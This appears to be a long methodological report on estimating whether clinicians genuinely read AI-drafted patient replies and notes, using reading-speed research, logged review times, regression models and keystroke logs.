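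One experiment measured top reading speed by showing participants paragraphs of 95 to 125 words, about the length of a drafted reply, for shorter and shorter times until they could no longer answer at least three of four questions. The median top speed was 790 words per minute, and the fastest participant reached 1,652. At 790, a reader would finish a 103-word draft in 8 seconds. Brysbaert compares such speeds to sprinting, because people can keep them up only briefly and need to recover afterwards. Few clinicians are likely to read their inbox that fast.

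### What skimming costs

Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on speed reading in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* and found a trade-off between speed and accuracy. They think it unlikely that people can go from about 250 words per minute to 500 or 750 and still understand a text equally well. Skimming gives moderate comprehension, which is enough for some purposes, but whether it is enough for approving a medical text depends on what skimmers miss.

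Soltan, Warrington and colleagues (2025), in *Reading and skimming clinical information*, tested this with fourth-year medical students at the University of Leicester, using a device that tracked their eye movements. In the first experiment, 28 students saw five-line descriptions of patients. They had to read some carefully, with a question about a detail after each one, and skim others for the gist, with only occasional questions. The averages for texts in a legible font were:

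| | Careful reading | Skimming |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (words per minute) | 202 | 471 |
| Total time per text | 21.9 s | 9.2 s |
| Time on first pass over the words | 5.5 s | 4.3 s |
| Time on re-reading | 12.4 s | 3.0 s |

Careful reading took longer than skimming mostly because readers spent more time re-reading. Re-reading took over nine seconds longer, while the first pass took only about a second longer.

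For clinical drafts, 202 words per minute may be a better assumption than 238. But that figure comes from only 28 students, who expected a question after every text. Their reading speeds also varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 75 words per minute.

In another of the experiments, which is more directly relevant to errors in drafts, twenty students read single sentences about medicine, some of them false. One false sentence was that type 2 diabetes can cause "panda eyes", a pattern of bruising around the eyes. When the students read carefully, they spent an average of 2.1 seconds re-reading false sentences and 1.7 seconds re-reading true ones, presumably because the false ones clashed with what they knew. When they skimmed, the averages were 0.53 and 0.45 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

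This suggests that skimmers often fail to notice a statement that contradicts their medical knowledge. Soltan and colleagues did not ask the students whether they had noticed, and a larger experiment might find a small effect in skimming too. Even in careful reading, the contradiction added only 0.4 seconds, so recorded review time could not show that a clinician had spotted an error and paused over it.

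Context makes reading faster. In a third experiment, students read a list of symptoms after a sentence that either named the diagnosis or had it blanked out. With the diagnosis, careful readers spent about 14% less time looking at the symptoms. A clinician who has just seen the patient has much more context, and may well read a draft faster than a student reading about a stranger. This report cites no experiment with AI drafts that shows how much faster, so expected reading time is only a rough guide.

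### Which parts of a note physicians read

The formula applies one speed to every word, but physicians don't read notes that way. Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014), in *What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?*, tracked the eye movements of ten hospitalists, physicians who treat patients on hospital wards. Each read three notes and then gave a simulated verbal handoff, the summary a doctor gives the colleague taking over.

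The hospitalists spent the most time on the "Impression and Plan" section, which they read very slowly. They read medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results very quickly, even when these sections were longer than the plan. Only 9% of what they said in the handoffs came from outside the plan section.

Physicians describe similar habits. In a French survey, *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, 28.5% of respondents said they read the entire report, and 17.4% said they read only the conclusion. Another 31.8% said they let the conclusion guide their reading of the findings.

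These habits may be sensible when a physician wants to know what is wrong with a patient and what happens next. Much of what the hospitalists skipped was data that the record system had copied into the note, and they were reading to brief a colleague. But a clinician who signs an AI scribe's note takes responsibility for all of it, including a medication list that the language model may have put together from a conversation. Clinicians who read AI drafts the same way are most likely to miss errors in the lists.

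Total review time can hide differences in how carefully a physician reads each section. For example, a 600-word note might contain 150 words of plan, 250 words of history and 200 words of lists. Reading all of it at 238 words per minute would take 151 seconds. A physician who reads the plan at 150 words per minute, reads the history at 238 and skims the lists at 471 would spend 60, 63 and 25 seconds on the three parts. That totals 148 seconds, almost the same as for a physician who reads every section with equal care.

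### Looking for errors and checking the chart

A reviewer has to look for mistakes, which is different from reading for comprehension. Brysbaert left proofreading studies out of the meta-analysis, so its figure of 238 words per minute does not measure proofreading speed.

Some older reading tests that Brysbaert describes come closer to reviewing a draft. Students read short paragraphs and marked the one word in each that spoiled its sense. In one example, somebody goes to town for shoes but forgets to go to the "flower-store" to get them. Students read about 309 words per minute on easy texts. On two tests with harder, college-level texts, they read 212 words per minute on one and between 130 and 154 on the other. These speeds include the time spent marking words, and the tests differed in other ways, but the results suggest that looking for errors in difficult text can take much longer than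 ordinary reading.

In those tests, the wrong word clashed with the rest of its paragraph, but an error in an AI draft may fit its paragraph. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise simulated records from general practice. According to one summary, a patient's diabetes medication was to be increased because the disease was getting harder to control. A doctor who compared the summary with the record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. Re-reading the summary would not have revealed the error, because the explanation it gave was medically plausible.

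The doctors in that study also timed themselves reading and absorbing each record, which covered ten consultations. The median was 7 minutes 8 seconds, and the times ranged from 1 minute 25 seconds to 20 minutes. A summary of about 100 words, the length they asked GPT-4 for, takes 25 seconds to read at 238 words per minute. Reading the record therefore took about 17 times as long as reading the summary would. The doctors were reading to write their own summaries, so looking up a single fact would be much quicker.

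The reviewer's purpose thus makes a large difference to the time a 160-word draft should take:

| Purpose | Speed (words per minute) | Time for 160 words |
|---|---|---|
| Skimming for the gist | 471 | 20 s |
| Reading for comprehension | 202 to 238 | 40 to 48 s |
| Finding a word that does not fit, in harder texts | 130 to 212 | 45 to 74 s |
| Checking against the chart | Does not apply | Reading time plus lookups, from seconds to minutes |

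A clinician who remembers the relevant facts may not need to look anything up. When a clinician doesn't remember them, a review that lasts exactly as long as the formula predicts may have included no checking.

### Two drafts from UC San Diego

Tai-Seale and colleagues printed two complete drafts, which make it possible to try the formula on real text. The first, of 103 words, answers a patient with knee and elbow pain. The second, of 160 words, deals with a prescription, vaccines and laboratory tests. Without any fixed time, they should take:

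| Speed (words per minute) | 103 words | 160 words |
|---|---|---|
| 202 (students reading clinical text carefully) | 31 s | 48 s |
| 238 (average for non-fiction) | 26 s | 40 s |
| 400 (a fast reader, or light skimming) | 15 s | 24 s |
| 471 (students skimming clinical text) | 13 s | 20 s |
| 790 (median top speed in short bursts) | 8 s | 12 s |

Correcting for word length changes the estimates little. Words in both drafts average about 4.8 characters, so the reading times at average speed rise to 27 and 42 seconds.

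Physicians with access to drafts had a median read time of 31 seconds, which also had to cover the patient's message. At 238 words per minute, 31 seconds is enough for about 123 words. Reading the shorter draft would leave 5 seconds for the message, and the longer draft would take more than 31 seconds by itself. At 400 words per minute, a physician would have just enough time to read the shorter draft and a 100-word message.

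If drafts of this length were typical, many physicians could not have read both the message and the whole draft at an ordinary speed before clicking to start a reply. They may have read faster, read only part of the draft, or read it later.

This does not show that clinicians approved drafts unread. They could keep reading after the click, and some messages had no draft because the software wrote drafts for only four types of request. The two printed drafts may also be longer than most. In the group that received drafts first, the median reply sent during the first three weeks was 304 characters long, while the shorter printed draft was 498, not counting spaces.

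Read times also varied widely around the median. In that group and period, the middle half ranged from 15 to 70 seconds. At least a quarter of replies had a read time of 70 seconds or more, enough to read a message and draft totaling 278 words at average speed. Another quarter had 15 seconds or less, enough for only 60 words. Short read times were also common in the three weeks before the drafts arrived, when a quarter of the same physicians' read times were 11 seconds or less. They can occur because some messages are very short and physicians sometimes reopen a message they have already read. An auditor without a baseline from before the drafts could easily blame them for short read times that were already common.

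For these two drafts, the physicians' replies are better evidence of reading than any average. The first draft mentioned a possible x-ray or physical therapy for the elbow. The physician kept only the opening sentence and told the patient that an examination should come first. The second draft included an offer to prescribe a particular dose, but the physician wrote back that the pharmacy had said it could not be split, and asked the patient about side effects. The draft also included a promise that the physician would review the patient's records, and the physician reported having done so. The formula allows 40 seconds for this draft, which would not cover a look through the records or any contact with the pharmacy.

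### Drafts that clinicians did not use

Clinicians may also spend time reading drafts they never use, and this time is hard to find in the logs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed audit logs from 75 health care professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. The professionals used 19.4% of drafts overall, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the model's instructions.

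When a clinician does not start from a draft, the log cannot show whether they read and rejected it, glanced at the first line, or ignored it.

*New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, a summary from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, reports that the study covered more than 55,000 messages. If 80% received no reply, there were about 44,000 unanswered messages with drafts. If each draft had 100 words, an invented but plausible length, reading them all at 238 words per minute would have taken about 300 hours, or four hours for each professional. The counts of used and unused drafts are compatible with clinicians having read all of these drafts or none of them.

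If a clinician reads a message and its draft at the same speed, the draft increases reading time by its length divided by the message's length. A 103-word draft beneath an 80-word message adds 129%, more than doubling the reading time. The increase is much smaller if the clinician sees from the first sentence that the draft is useless and stops reading.

The time clinicians spend reading drafts can cancel out the time that drafts save. The median response time in the New York study was 331 seconds when clinicians used a draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch. An average reader takes about as long as the 24-second difference to read 95 words. A clinician who reads a 95-word draft and rejects it therefore loses about as much time as a colleague saves by using one. NYU Tandon likewise reports that the time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the time saved.

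Even the 24 seconds may overstate the software's benefit. As in the Dutch study, clinicians chose when to use a draft. Those who wrote from scratch may have read the draft first, so their replies might have taken less than 355 seconds without the software.

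## Adjusting review times for length, reviewer and case

An expected reading time is enough to judge one review of one draft. A hospital that wants to compare thousands of reviews also has to allow for difficult cases and slow readers. The simplest correction deals only with length, by dividing the words in a draft by the time spent on it:

words per minute = 60 × words ÷ review time in seconds

### Words per minute in the Freiburg trial

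Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, used this measure for 15,615 discharge letters by 27 junior physicians at the university eye clinic in Freiburg, Germany. As a physician typed the closing section of a letter (diagnosis, treatment and follow-up), a language model suggested a continuation of the sentence, which the physician could accept with a keystroke or ignore by typing on. Eleven of the 27 physicians chose to keep using the tool after a trial phase.

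Users' average writing speed rose from 39.5 to 46.7 words per minute, and non-users' from 41.8 to 44.4. These writing speeds can't be compared with the average reading speed of 238 words per minute. At the users' new speed, a hypothetical 60-word closing section would take 77 seconds to write instead of 91.

The extra speed could mean that physicians typed less or that they checked less. Reading a suggested 15-word sentence takes about 4 seconds, while accepting it unread takes less than one. Both add 15 words to the letter, so a physician who accepts the sentence unread gets a higher speed score.

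The Freiburg timer makes it harder to tell which happened. It started when the physician clicked into the text editor and stopped when they moved to anything else, and the researchers removed any time after the last keystroke. They did this to avoid counting a phone call taken with the editor open as writing, but it also removes a silent final read-through. Suppose two physicians each write 60 words in 40 seconds, and one then spends 20 seconds rereading them. Both are recorded at 90 words per minute. Time spent outside the editor checking a value in the chart doesn't count either.

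Senior physicians reviewed every letter and sent some back for changes, so the number of review rounds gives some evidence about carelessness. The average per letter fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among users and from 1.27 to 1.23 among non-users, and the difference between these trends could be due to chance, so there is no sign that seniors rejected the faster writers' letters more often. But seniors could only send back letters in which they noticed errors, and Heilmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the count does not measure factual correctness. The researchers also had no consistent measure of case complexity, and they warn against treating a higher speed as proof of less time per document.

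### Why the ratio misleads

Words per minute would be a fair correction if a draft twice as long took twice as long to review. It doesn't, because every review also includes some fixed time. Suppose this is 8 seconds and a reviewer reads every word at 238 words per minute:

| Words in draft | Review time | Apparent speed (words per minute) | Apparent speed if approved unread after 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
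| 30 | 16 s | 116 | 225 |
| 100 | 33 s | 181 | 750 |
| 200 | 58 s | 205 | 1,500 |
| 600 | 159 s | 226 | 4,500 |

The same person, reading with the same care, appears to read a 600-word draft almost twice as fast as a 30-word one. A reviewer who approves the 30-word draft without reading it has a measured speed of 225 words per minute, about the same as someone who reads the whole 600-word draft. An auditor who looked for high speeds would miss the unread short draft.

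Biologists make a similar mistake when they divide an animal's heart weight by its body weight to correct for size. Oestereicher, da Silva-Buttkus and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on simulations and data from more than 25,000 mice in *Rethinking ratio-based normalization towards model-based approaches in heart weight analysis*. They found that a ratio is reliable only when the two quantities are strictly proportional, so that the line relating them passes through zero. Otherwise the ratio can create a difference between groups where none exists or reverse a real one. Review time isn't strictly proportional to draft length, because even an empty draft takes a few seconds to open and approve.

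Measuring review speed in words per minute can also create a false trend over time. If a clinic's drafts grew from 50 words to 59, a reviewer who read them as before would appear to speed up from 146 to 155 words per minute.

The analyst could subtract the fixed time before dividing. *Analytical approaches to account for muscle size when evaluating strength* describes a dispute over the same correction in muscle research, where some researchers find it effective and others find that the adjusted ratio still depends on size. The correction is unreliable for short drafts. If the analyst subtracts 8 seconds and a reviewer approves a 30-word draft in 9, the remaining second gives a speed of 1,800 words per minute, and an approval in 7 seconds would give a negative speed.

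### Modelling the logarithm of review time

A regression avoids the ratio by estimating from the data how much review time rises with length. It can adjust for the case and the reviewer at the same time.

Psychologists use a similar model for computer-based tests. In the basic version, described in *A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Ability* (2018), the logarithm of the time a person takes over a question equals the time the question requires, minus the person's speed, plus random error. *Modelling and Using Response Times in Online Courses* (2018) traces the use of logarithms for this purpose back to at least 1983. It also mentions a 2005 study that added question length to model student disengagement, a problem similar to clinicians leaving drafts unread.

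For AI drafts, the model could be:

log(review time) = a + b × log(words) + case terms + draft-type term + reviewer's baseline + residual

The residual is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The analyst starts with a table that has one row per draft. The word count should come from the draft as it first appeared, because the reviewer's edits can change the length of the final text. Zero has no logarithm, so reviews with a recorded time of zero need a separate list.

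Logarithms suit review times because a few reviews last far longer than the rest. In one of the groups that Tai-Seale and colleagues studied in San Diego, the median read time before the drafts arrived was 26 seconds, and the middle half of read times ran from 11 to 69 seconds. The upper figure is 43 seconds above the median and the lower is 15 seconds below it. In natural logarithms, those distances are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.86, so a few interrupted reviews influence the result much less.

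The slope b measures how review time grows with length. Using words per minute amounts to setting b to 1, which makes time proportional to words. In the example with 8 seconds of fixed time, a draft 20 times as long takes only about 10 times as long to review, so b is about 0.78.

A straight line only approximates the relationship between draft length and review time. A line drawn through the times for 30 and 600 words predicts 40 seconds for a 100-word draft that takes 33. If drafts vary widely in length, the analyst can fit a curve by adding the square of log(words), or fit replies and notes separately.

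Case terms adjust for the extra thought some patients need. In *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter*, Iscoe, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) identify some candidate terms using 35,187 visits to three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system. After adjustment for other factors, physicians spent 2.8 minutes longer in the record for the most urgent patients than for the least urgent. A handover between physicians added 2.1 minutes, and admission to hospital added half a minute compared with discharge. These figures cover all work in the record, so a hospital would have to estimate the effects on review time from its own data. It should measure case difficulty using only features known before the review began. That excludes, for example, time spent looking things up in the chart, which is part of the review.

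The draft-type term separates replies from visit notes, and perhaps one specialty's notes from another's. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that physicians changed a median of 8.3% of the AI's words in family practice notes and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat notes. More rewriting usually takes more time, so an analyst interested mainly in reading can also fit the model to unedited drafts alone.

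Individual physicians in that study differed even more. The average share of words each one changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A separate baseline for each reviewer allows for differences in such habits and in reading speed. The San Diego model used a separate baseline for each physician, with the logarithm of read time as the outcome, but it had no term for length or case.

The usual method is a mixed-effects model, which pulls a reviewer's baseline toward the group average when that reviewer has few drafts, because two or three reviews are weak evidence of a person's habits.

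Reviewers may also differ in how much extra length slows them down. *Task Sensitivity in L2 English Speakers' Syntactic Processing* reports an experiment in which each additional character added more reading time for second-language readers than for native speakers. If review times are modeled on a logarithmic scale, a separate baseline for each reviewer accounts for someone who is, for example, 30% slower on every draft. If slow readers are slower only on long drafts, the model also needs a separate slope for length for each reviewer.

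The last step is to examine the residuals, much as reading researchers have long done. *Cross-linguistic evidence for memory storage costs in filler-gap dependencies with wh-adjuncts* predicted each participant's reading times from word length and subtracted the predictions from the measured times. *Anaphoric Pronouns and the Computation of Prominence Profiles* also corrected for readers speeding up during a session. A model of review times could likewise include how many AI drafts the reviewer had already reviewed.

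Here is the calculation for one 160-word reply, with invented coefficients:

| Step | Logarithm | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value and length: −0.25 + 0.8 × 5.08 | 3.81 | 45 |
| Message about a change of medication: add 0.20 | 4.01 | 55 |
| Reviewer who is usually quick: subtract 0.30 | 3.71 | 41 |
| Actual review | 2.64 | 14 |
| Residual: 2.64 − 3.71 | −1.07 | |

Converting the residual back from logarithms gives 0.34, so the review took about a third of the predicted time. The analyst can then check whether large negative residuals cluster by reviewer, draft type or time of day.

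The predicted 41 seconds is how long this reviewer usually takes over such a draft, not how long it takes to read. If reviewers often approved drafts unread, their short times would be in the data and would lower the prediction.

### Which words to count

A finished note mixes text from several sources, and a reviewer has no reason to read all of it with equal care. The reviewer may have typed some of it minutes earlier, and other parts may be template wording or laboratory results that the system inserted.

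Hospitals that use Epic can separate much of this text, because the system assigns every character in a note to one of 12 sources. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) grouped these sources into copied, templated and direct (typed or dictated) text for 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon. The median note by a resident (a physician in training) had 10,690 characters. Residents' notes were 50% copied text, 34% text from templates and similar tools, and 16% direct text.

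To estimate reading time, the analyst has to convert characters to words. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, counted 327,577 characters and 54,140 words in the final scribe notes from a Melbourne hospital, or about six characters per word. At that rate, the median resident note in Oregon has about 1,780 words and takes seven and a half minutes to read at 238 words per minute. If 16% of the note is direct text, reading only that part takes 72 seconds. The expected time therefore differs about sixfold depending on which words the analyst counts.

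Some repeated text will be familiar to the reviewer. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* found that 54.1% of duplicated text came from the same author's earlier writing. The rest came from other people, so an analyst shouldn't assume that the reviewer knows it.

Instead of leaving text out altogether, the analyst can give each source a weight. For example, a 600-word note might contain:

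| Source | Words | Invented weight | Weighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text from the AI | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Imported results | 150 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Standard template wording | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Text the reviewer typed | 50 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Total | 600 | | 395 |

At 238 words per minute, the expected reading time falls from 151 to 100 seconds. No study cited here establishes the right weights, so the analyst should try several sets and report whether the conclusions change. The safest way to argue that a review was too short for anyone to have read the AI's text is to count only that text, because this gives the shortest expected time.

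A low weight reflects how people are likely to read, and doesn't mean the text is safe to skip. Grattan and colleagues checked the copied text in 173 resident notes against orders, results and other records. They found 521 errors, most of them in the assessment and plan, and 86% of the notes had at least one. If an AI draft repeats old text, the reviewer still has to decide whether it is true today.

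### Emergency notes at Stanford

A large study from Stanford's emergency department, published in July 2026, shows how much these choices matter. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* covers 10,344 visits handled by 100 attending physicians. They used an ambient scribe in 1,881 of them (18.2%). The medians for note length and for documentation time during the shift make a rough comparison possible:

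| | With scribe | Without scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in note | 8,628 | 8,874 |
| Words, at six characters each | about 1,440 | about 1,480 |
| Reading time at 238 words per minute | 6.0 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| Logged documentation time | 152 s | 215 s |
| Apparent speed (words per minute) | 568 | 413 |

The median scribe note would take about six minutes to read, but the median logged time was two and a half minutes. Conventional notes show the same kind of gap, so the gap alone can't be attributed to AI or taken as proof that physicians sign AI notes unread. The 215 seconds logged for a conventional note had to cover writing as well as reading. At 52 words per minute, the average typing speed that Akhlaghi and colleagues assume, a physician could type only about 186 words in that time. Unless physicians dictated a great deal, most of the text must have come from templates, imported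 data or copying.

The same is probably true of much of the text in the scribe notes. The medians cover whole notes and don't show how many words the AI wrote. In Melbourne, the median AI draft had 168 words, which take 42 seconds to read. If the AI's share of a Stanford note were that small, 152 seconds would be more than enough to read it. The two hospitals used different software, so this comparison only illustrates how much the answer depends on the word count.

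The apparent speeds are also ratios of median note length to median time. The visit with the median note length is probably not the visit with the median time, and short times may belong mostly to short notes. The published quartiles give a firmer basis for an estimate, because at least half of the scribe notes had 8,628 characters (about 1,440 words) or more, and at least three-quarters of scribe visits had a logged time of 242 seconds or less. At least a quarter of scribe visits must therefore meet both conditions. In those visits, reading the whole note in the logged time would have required a speed of about 357 words per minute or faster. That is quick for a complete reading, but the figure still depends on how the time was logged and on counting every word.

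Epic's 5-second cutoff may also have removed silent reading from the logged times. Pelletier, Wolski and Rush (2026) criticise this cutoff in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes in the emergency department*, a commentary on an earlier study from the same department. They ask why 15 seconds spent thinking about how to document a visit should not count as documentation. They also note that clinicians can edit the scribe's notes in a web portal, and that the health record's logs may not capture those edits. Review after the shift is less likely to explain the gap, because at least three-quarters of scribe visits had no logged documentation time after the shift.

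The Stanford researchers also fitted a mixed-effects model that adjusted for the patient's age, urgency, number of diagnoses and area of the department. In this model, scribe use was associated with 72.6 fewer seconds of documentation per visit. The model had no term for note length because the researchers wanted to measure workload, not whether physicians had read the notes.

Differences between physicians accounted for 39% of the variance in documentation time. This is a strong reason to compare each physician with their own baseline, because comparing a naturally quick physician with a slow one would produce many false flags. But the 39% figure doesn't show why physicians differed. Typing speed, the use of templates, the choice of patients and a habit of signing without reading could all contribute to these differences.

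The full model explained only 42.6% of the variance, and the unexplained part had a standard deviation of about 139 seconds. For a typical low-urgency patient in a main department bed, the model predicted 187 seconds with the scribe, so a logged time of 60 seconds would be less than one standard deviation below the prediction. Times in seconds are skewed, and a model of their logarithms with a term for length might work better for short times. As published, the model is useful for comparing groups of visits but could not identify an individual unread note.

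### The trap in personal baselines

A personal baseline is good for detecting change. *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (2026) proposes a model in which the logarithm of a person's response times shifts at an unknown point in a series of tasks. If a reviewer took about 40 seconds over similar drafts in spring and about 15 in autumn, the shift would be about −0.98 in natural logs. The reviewer may have begun to trust the drafts too much, or may have learned where the drafts usually contain mistakes.

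Some changes in review time appear only because the baseline was unusual. Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, studied 17 clinicians at NYU Langone Health before and after they received AI summaries of patients' earlier notes. The six who had spent the longest on chart review cut it by 49 seconds per visit, while the other eleven cut it by one second. The summaries may have helped slow reviewers most, but Silberlust and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an extreme result to be closer to average the next time, could explain part of the difference. An auditor who compares reviewers with their own past therefore needs a long baseline period and, if possible, a comparison group of colleagues whose software did not change.

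A more serious problem is that someone who never reads drafts looks normal when compared with their own past reviews. Suppose two physicians review 160-word drafts. At 238 words per minute, plus 8 seconds of fixed time, each review should take about 48 seconds.

| | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual review time | 50 s | 8 s |
| Today's review time | 20 s | 8 s |
| Residual against own baseline | −0.92 | 0 |
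| Share of the 48 seconds needed | 41% | 17% |

The more consistently a reviewer fails to read drafts, the harder it is to detect by comparing review times with that reviewer's own baseline. Physician A approves every draft as fast as the screen allows, so A's residual is zero. The model instead flags a fast review by Physician B, who usually reads the drafts and may have read part of this one.

A mixed-effects model gradually absorbs a new reviewer's difference from the group into that reviewer's baseline. If 39% of the variance lay between reviewers, as at Stanford, the baseline would absorb about 39% of the difference after one draft and about 86% after ten. A new reviewer who never read the drafts would therefore stand out at first but become harder to detect as more data came in.

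Comparing reviewers with one another only partly solves the problem. Physician B's baseline would stand out if everyone else in the department read their drafts, but not if nobody did. Adjusting for case and draft type can also hide unread drafts. If all the physicians in a department skip the notes from video visits, the model's expected review time for those notes will be short, and the skipped reviews will look normal.

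The analyst therefore also needs an absolute comparison, which compares each review time with an expected reading time that does not come from the reviewers' own behaviour. Logged times from another hospital are a poor substitute because hospitals' systems time reviews so differently. For example, the median editing time Kashiouris and colleagues reported for AI-assisted notes at Inova is more than seven times the 152 seconds at Stanford.

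Another useful check is whether a reviewer's times rise with draft length. Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2021), in *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, use a similar idea to model test-taking. Their model assumes that the time for a genuine answer depends on the person's speed and on the question, while the time for a rapid guess depends on neither. Similarly, even a fast reader takes longer over a 600-word draft than a 30-word one, but Physician B takes 8 seconds over both. Fitting a separate slope of time against length for each reviewer would reveal this even if B's usual time were not especially short.

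A flat slope does not prove that a reviewer isn't reading, either. A physician who reads only the plan of each note may show little increase with length, and one who reads drafts on a phone before signing them at a desk may show none in the desktop log. A reviewer who doesn't read can also show a slight upward slope, because scrolling to the bottom of a long note takes longer. Estimating the slope requires many drafts of different lengths from the same reviewer, so this check is better evidence of a reviewer's habits than of whether they read any single draft.

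## What keystroke and typing records add

A 20-second review is stronger evidence of reading if the clinician spent part of it correcting a dose. Typing records can show such a correction, and sometimes changes that the clinician made and then undid. These records come in two forms that are easy to confuse. Hospitals that use Epic can get counts of how many characters in a note were entered by each method, such as typing, copying or AI. Writing researchers use keystroke logs, which record the time of every key press and cursor movement while someone edits a text.

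### Character counts by method of entry

Epic stores these counts in its note attribution table. The Stanford study *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* used the table to identify AI scribe visits, defined as those whose notes contained any AI-generated characters. It took documentation times from a separate log with hourly totals. Even combined, text counts and hourly totals don't show when during a review a physician typed something.

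Character counts work well for comparing groups of notes. Kashiouris and colleagues, for example, found that clinicians at Inova typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note. Counts are less useful for judging how well a clinician reviewed a single draft, because changing two characters can matter more than changing two hundred.

An analyst also needs to know whether the counts include text that a clinician typed and later deleted. The analyst can check by typing a sentence in a mock note, deleting it, signing the note and looking at the table. If the counts include only text left in the signed note, a physician who deleted a whole AI draft and started again would appear never to have had one.

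### What a keystroke log contains

In the invented log below, a physician changes "5 mg" to "10 mg" in a drafted reply and then adds a greeting.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Place in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Clicks in front of "5" | Character 212 |
| 0.62 | Deletes "5" | Character 212 |
| 0.90 | Types "1" | Character 212 |
| 1.06 | Types "0" | Character 213 |
| 5.30 | Clicks at the top of the reply | Character 1 |
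| 6.10 to 7.70 | Types "Hi Maria," | Characters 1 to 9 |

A character count for this reply would give only the total of 11 typed characters, nine of which were in the greeting. The keystroke log shows where each of the two changes was made, so an analyst can see that one altered a dose.

Ordinary word processors don't keep keystroke records. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, first considered Google Docs and Microsoft Word for studying how people edit scientific text, but both save versions at fixed intervals and lose many of the edits made in between. An extension for Google Docs kept every character but could not export the history. So the researchers built their own editor from Firepad, an open-source program, to store the time, place and content of each keystroke.

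Participants in the pilot runs copied the text, edited it in another program and pasted it back. The researchers had to add illustrated instructions and screening questions, and they disabled copying. A hospital would have the same problem with clinicians who edit a draft in the scribe's own window and paste the result into the health record.

Translation researchers have ready-made tools for recording keystrokes. Inputlog can record them while a translator works in a commercial translation program. Translog, which dates from the 1990s, provides its own editing environment. Newer tools such as PosEdiOn also calculate measures of effort automatically.

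Translation tools often show the translator one sentence at a time, so the log has a separate time for each sentence, even one the translator leaves unchanged. A clinician usually sees the whole draft at once, so a keystroke log can't show how long they spent on each sentence they didn't edit.

### Pauses, bursts and revisions

Raw keystroke logs are long and hard to interpret, so researchers break them into larger units. A pause is a gap between events longer than some threshold. A burst is a run of activity between pauses, and a revision is an insertion, deletion or replacement of text.

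The pause threshold matters as much here as the inactivity cutoff does for review time. With a threshold of two seconds, the invented log contains one pause, the 4.24 seconds between typing "0" and clicking at the top. With a threshold of 300 milliseconds, it contains three, because the gaps before the deletion and before the greeting also count. Some researchers ignore cursor movements and measure only the gaps between changes to the text. By that rule, the log contains one pause, of 5.04 seconds, at either threshold.

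Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*, tested several pause thresholds on logs from five translation students correcting machine translations from Spanish into English. Lowering the threshold from 500 to 300 milliseconds raised the average number of pauses per word from 0.43 to 0.58. The two sets of values correlated at 0.96, so the sentences with the most pauses were largely the same. The researchers rejected a threshold of 200 milliseconds because people often take 150 milliseconds or more between letters during ordinary typing. A clinician who types with two fingers could take more than even 300 milliseconds between many letters.

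Researchers are interested in pauses because they may reveal thinking. The usual argument is that writers type what they have already decided, pause to make the next decision, and pause longer when that decision is harder. But a writer may also stop typing to read, look something up or answer a colleague, and we can't tell which from the keystrokes alone.

### Effort in post-editing

Translators were correcting machine drafts long before clinicians were. Translation researchers call this work post-editing, and most of them use a division of effort that Hans Krings proposed in 2001:

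| Kind of effort | Meaning | Nearest equivalent in reviewing an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Time spent | Review time |
| Technical | Keyboard and mouse actions | Typing and other edits |
| Cognitive | Mental processing | Engagement |

Software can measure time and typing directly, but researchers can only estimate mental effort. Krings asked people to say their thoughts aloud as they worked, but they processed text about 30% faster when they didn't have to talk. Keystroke logs are attractive partly because they don't interrupt anyone.

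Krings thought that thinking and typing together produce the total time. Lacruz and colleagues consider it too simple to add thinking time to typing time, because people also think while they type. An analyst therefore can't subtract typing time from review time and count the rest as reading.

In an early test of pauses in post-editing, in 2006, Sharon O'Brien compared the pause ratio (total pause time divided by total time) for sentences that should have been easy or hard for a machine to translate. Hard sentences should have had higher ratios, but she found no significant difference.

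Lacruz, Shreve and Angelone (2012), in *Average Pause Ratio as an Indicator of Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*, suspected that the pause ratio hid a difference between long and short pauses. They proposed another measure:

average pause ratio = average time per pause ÷ average time per word

Their example is a 20-word sentence that takes 80 seconds to correct, including 40 seconds of pauses. The average time per word is 4 seconds. The pauses could be distributed in several ways:

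| Pauses | Pause ratio | Average time per pause | Average pause ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 20 seconds | 0.5 | 20 s | 5.0 |
| One of 20 seconds and twenty of 1 second | 0.5 | 1.9 s | 0.48 |
| Forty of 1 second | 0.5 | 1 s | 0.25 |

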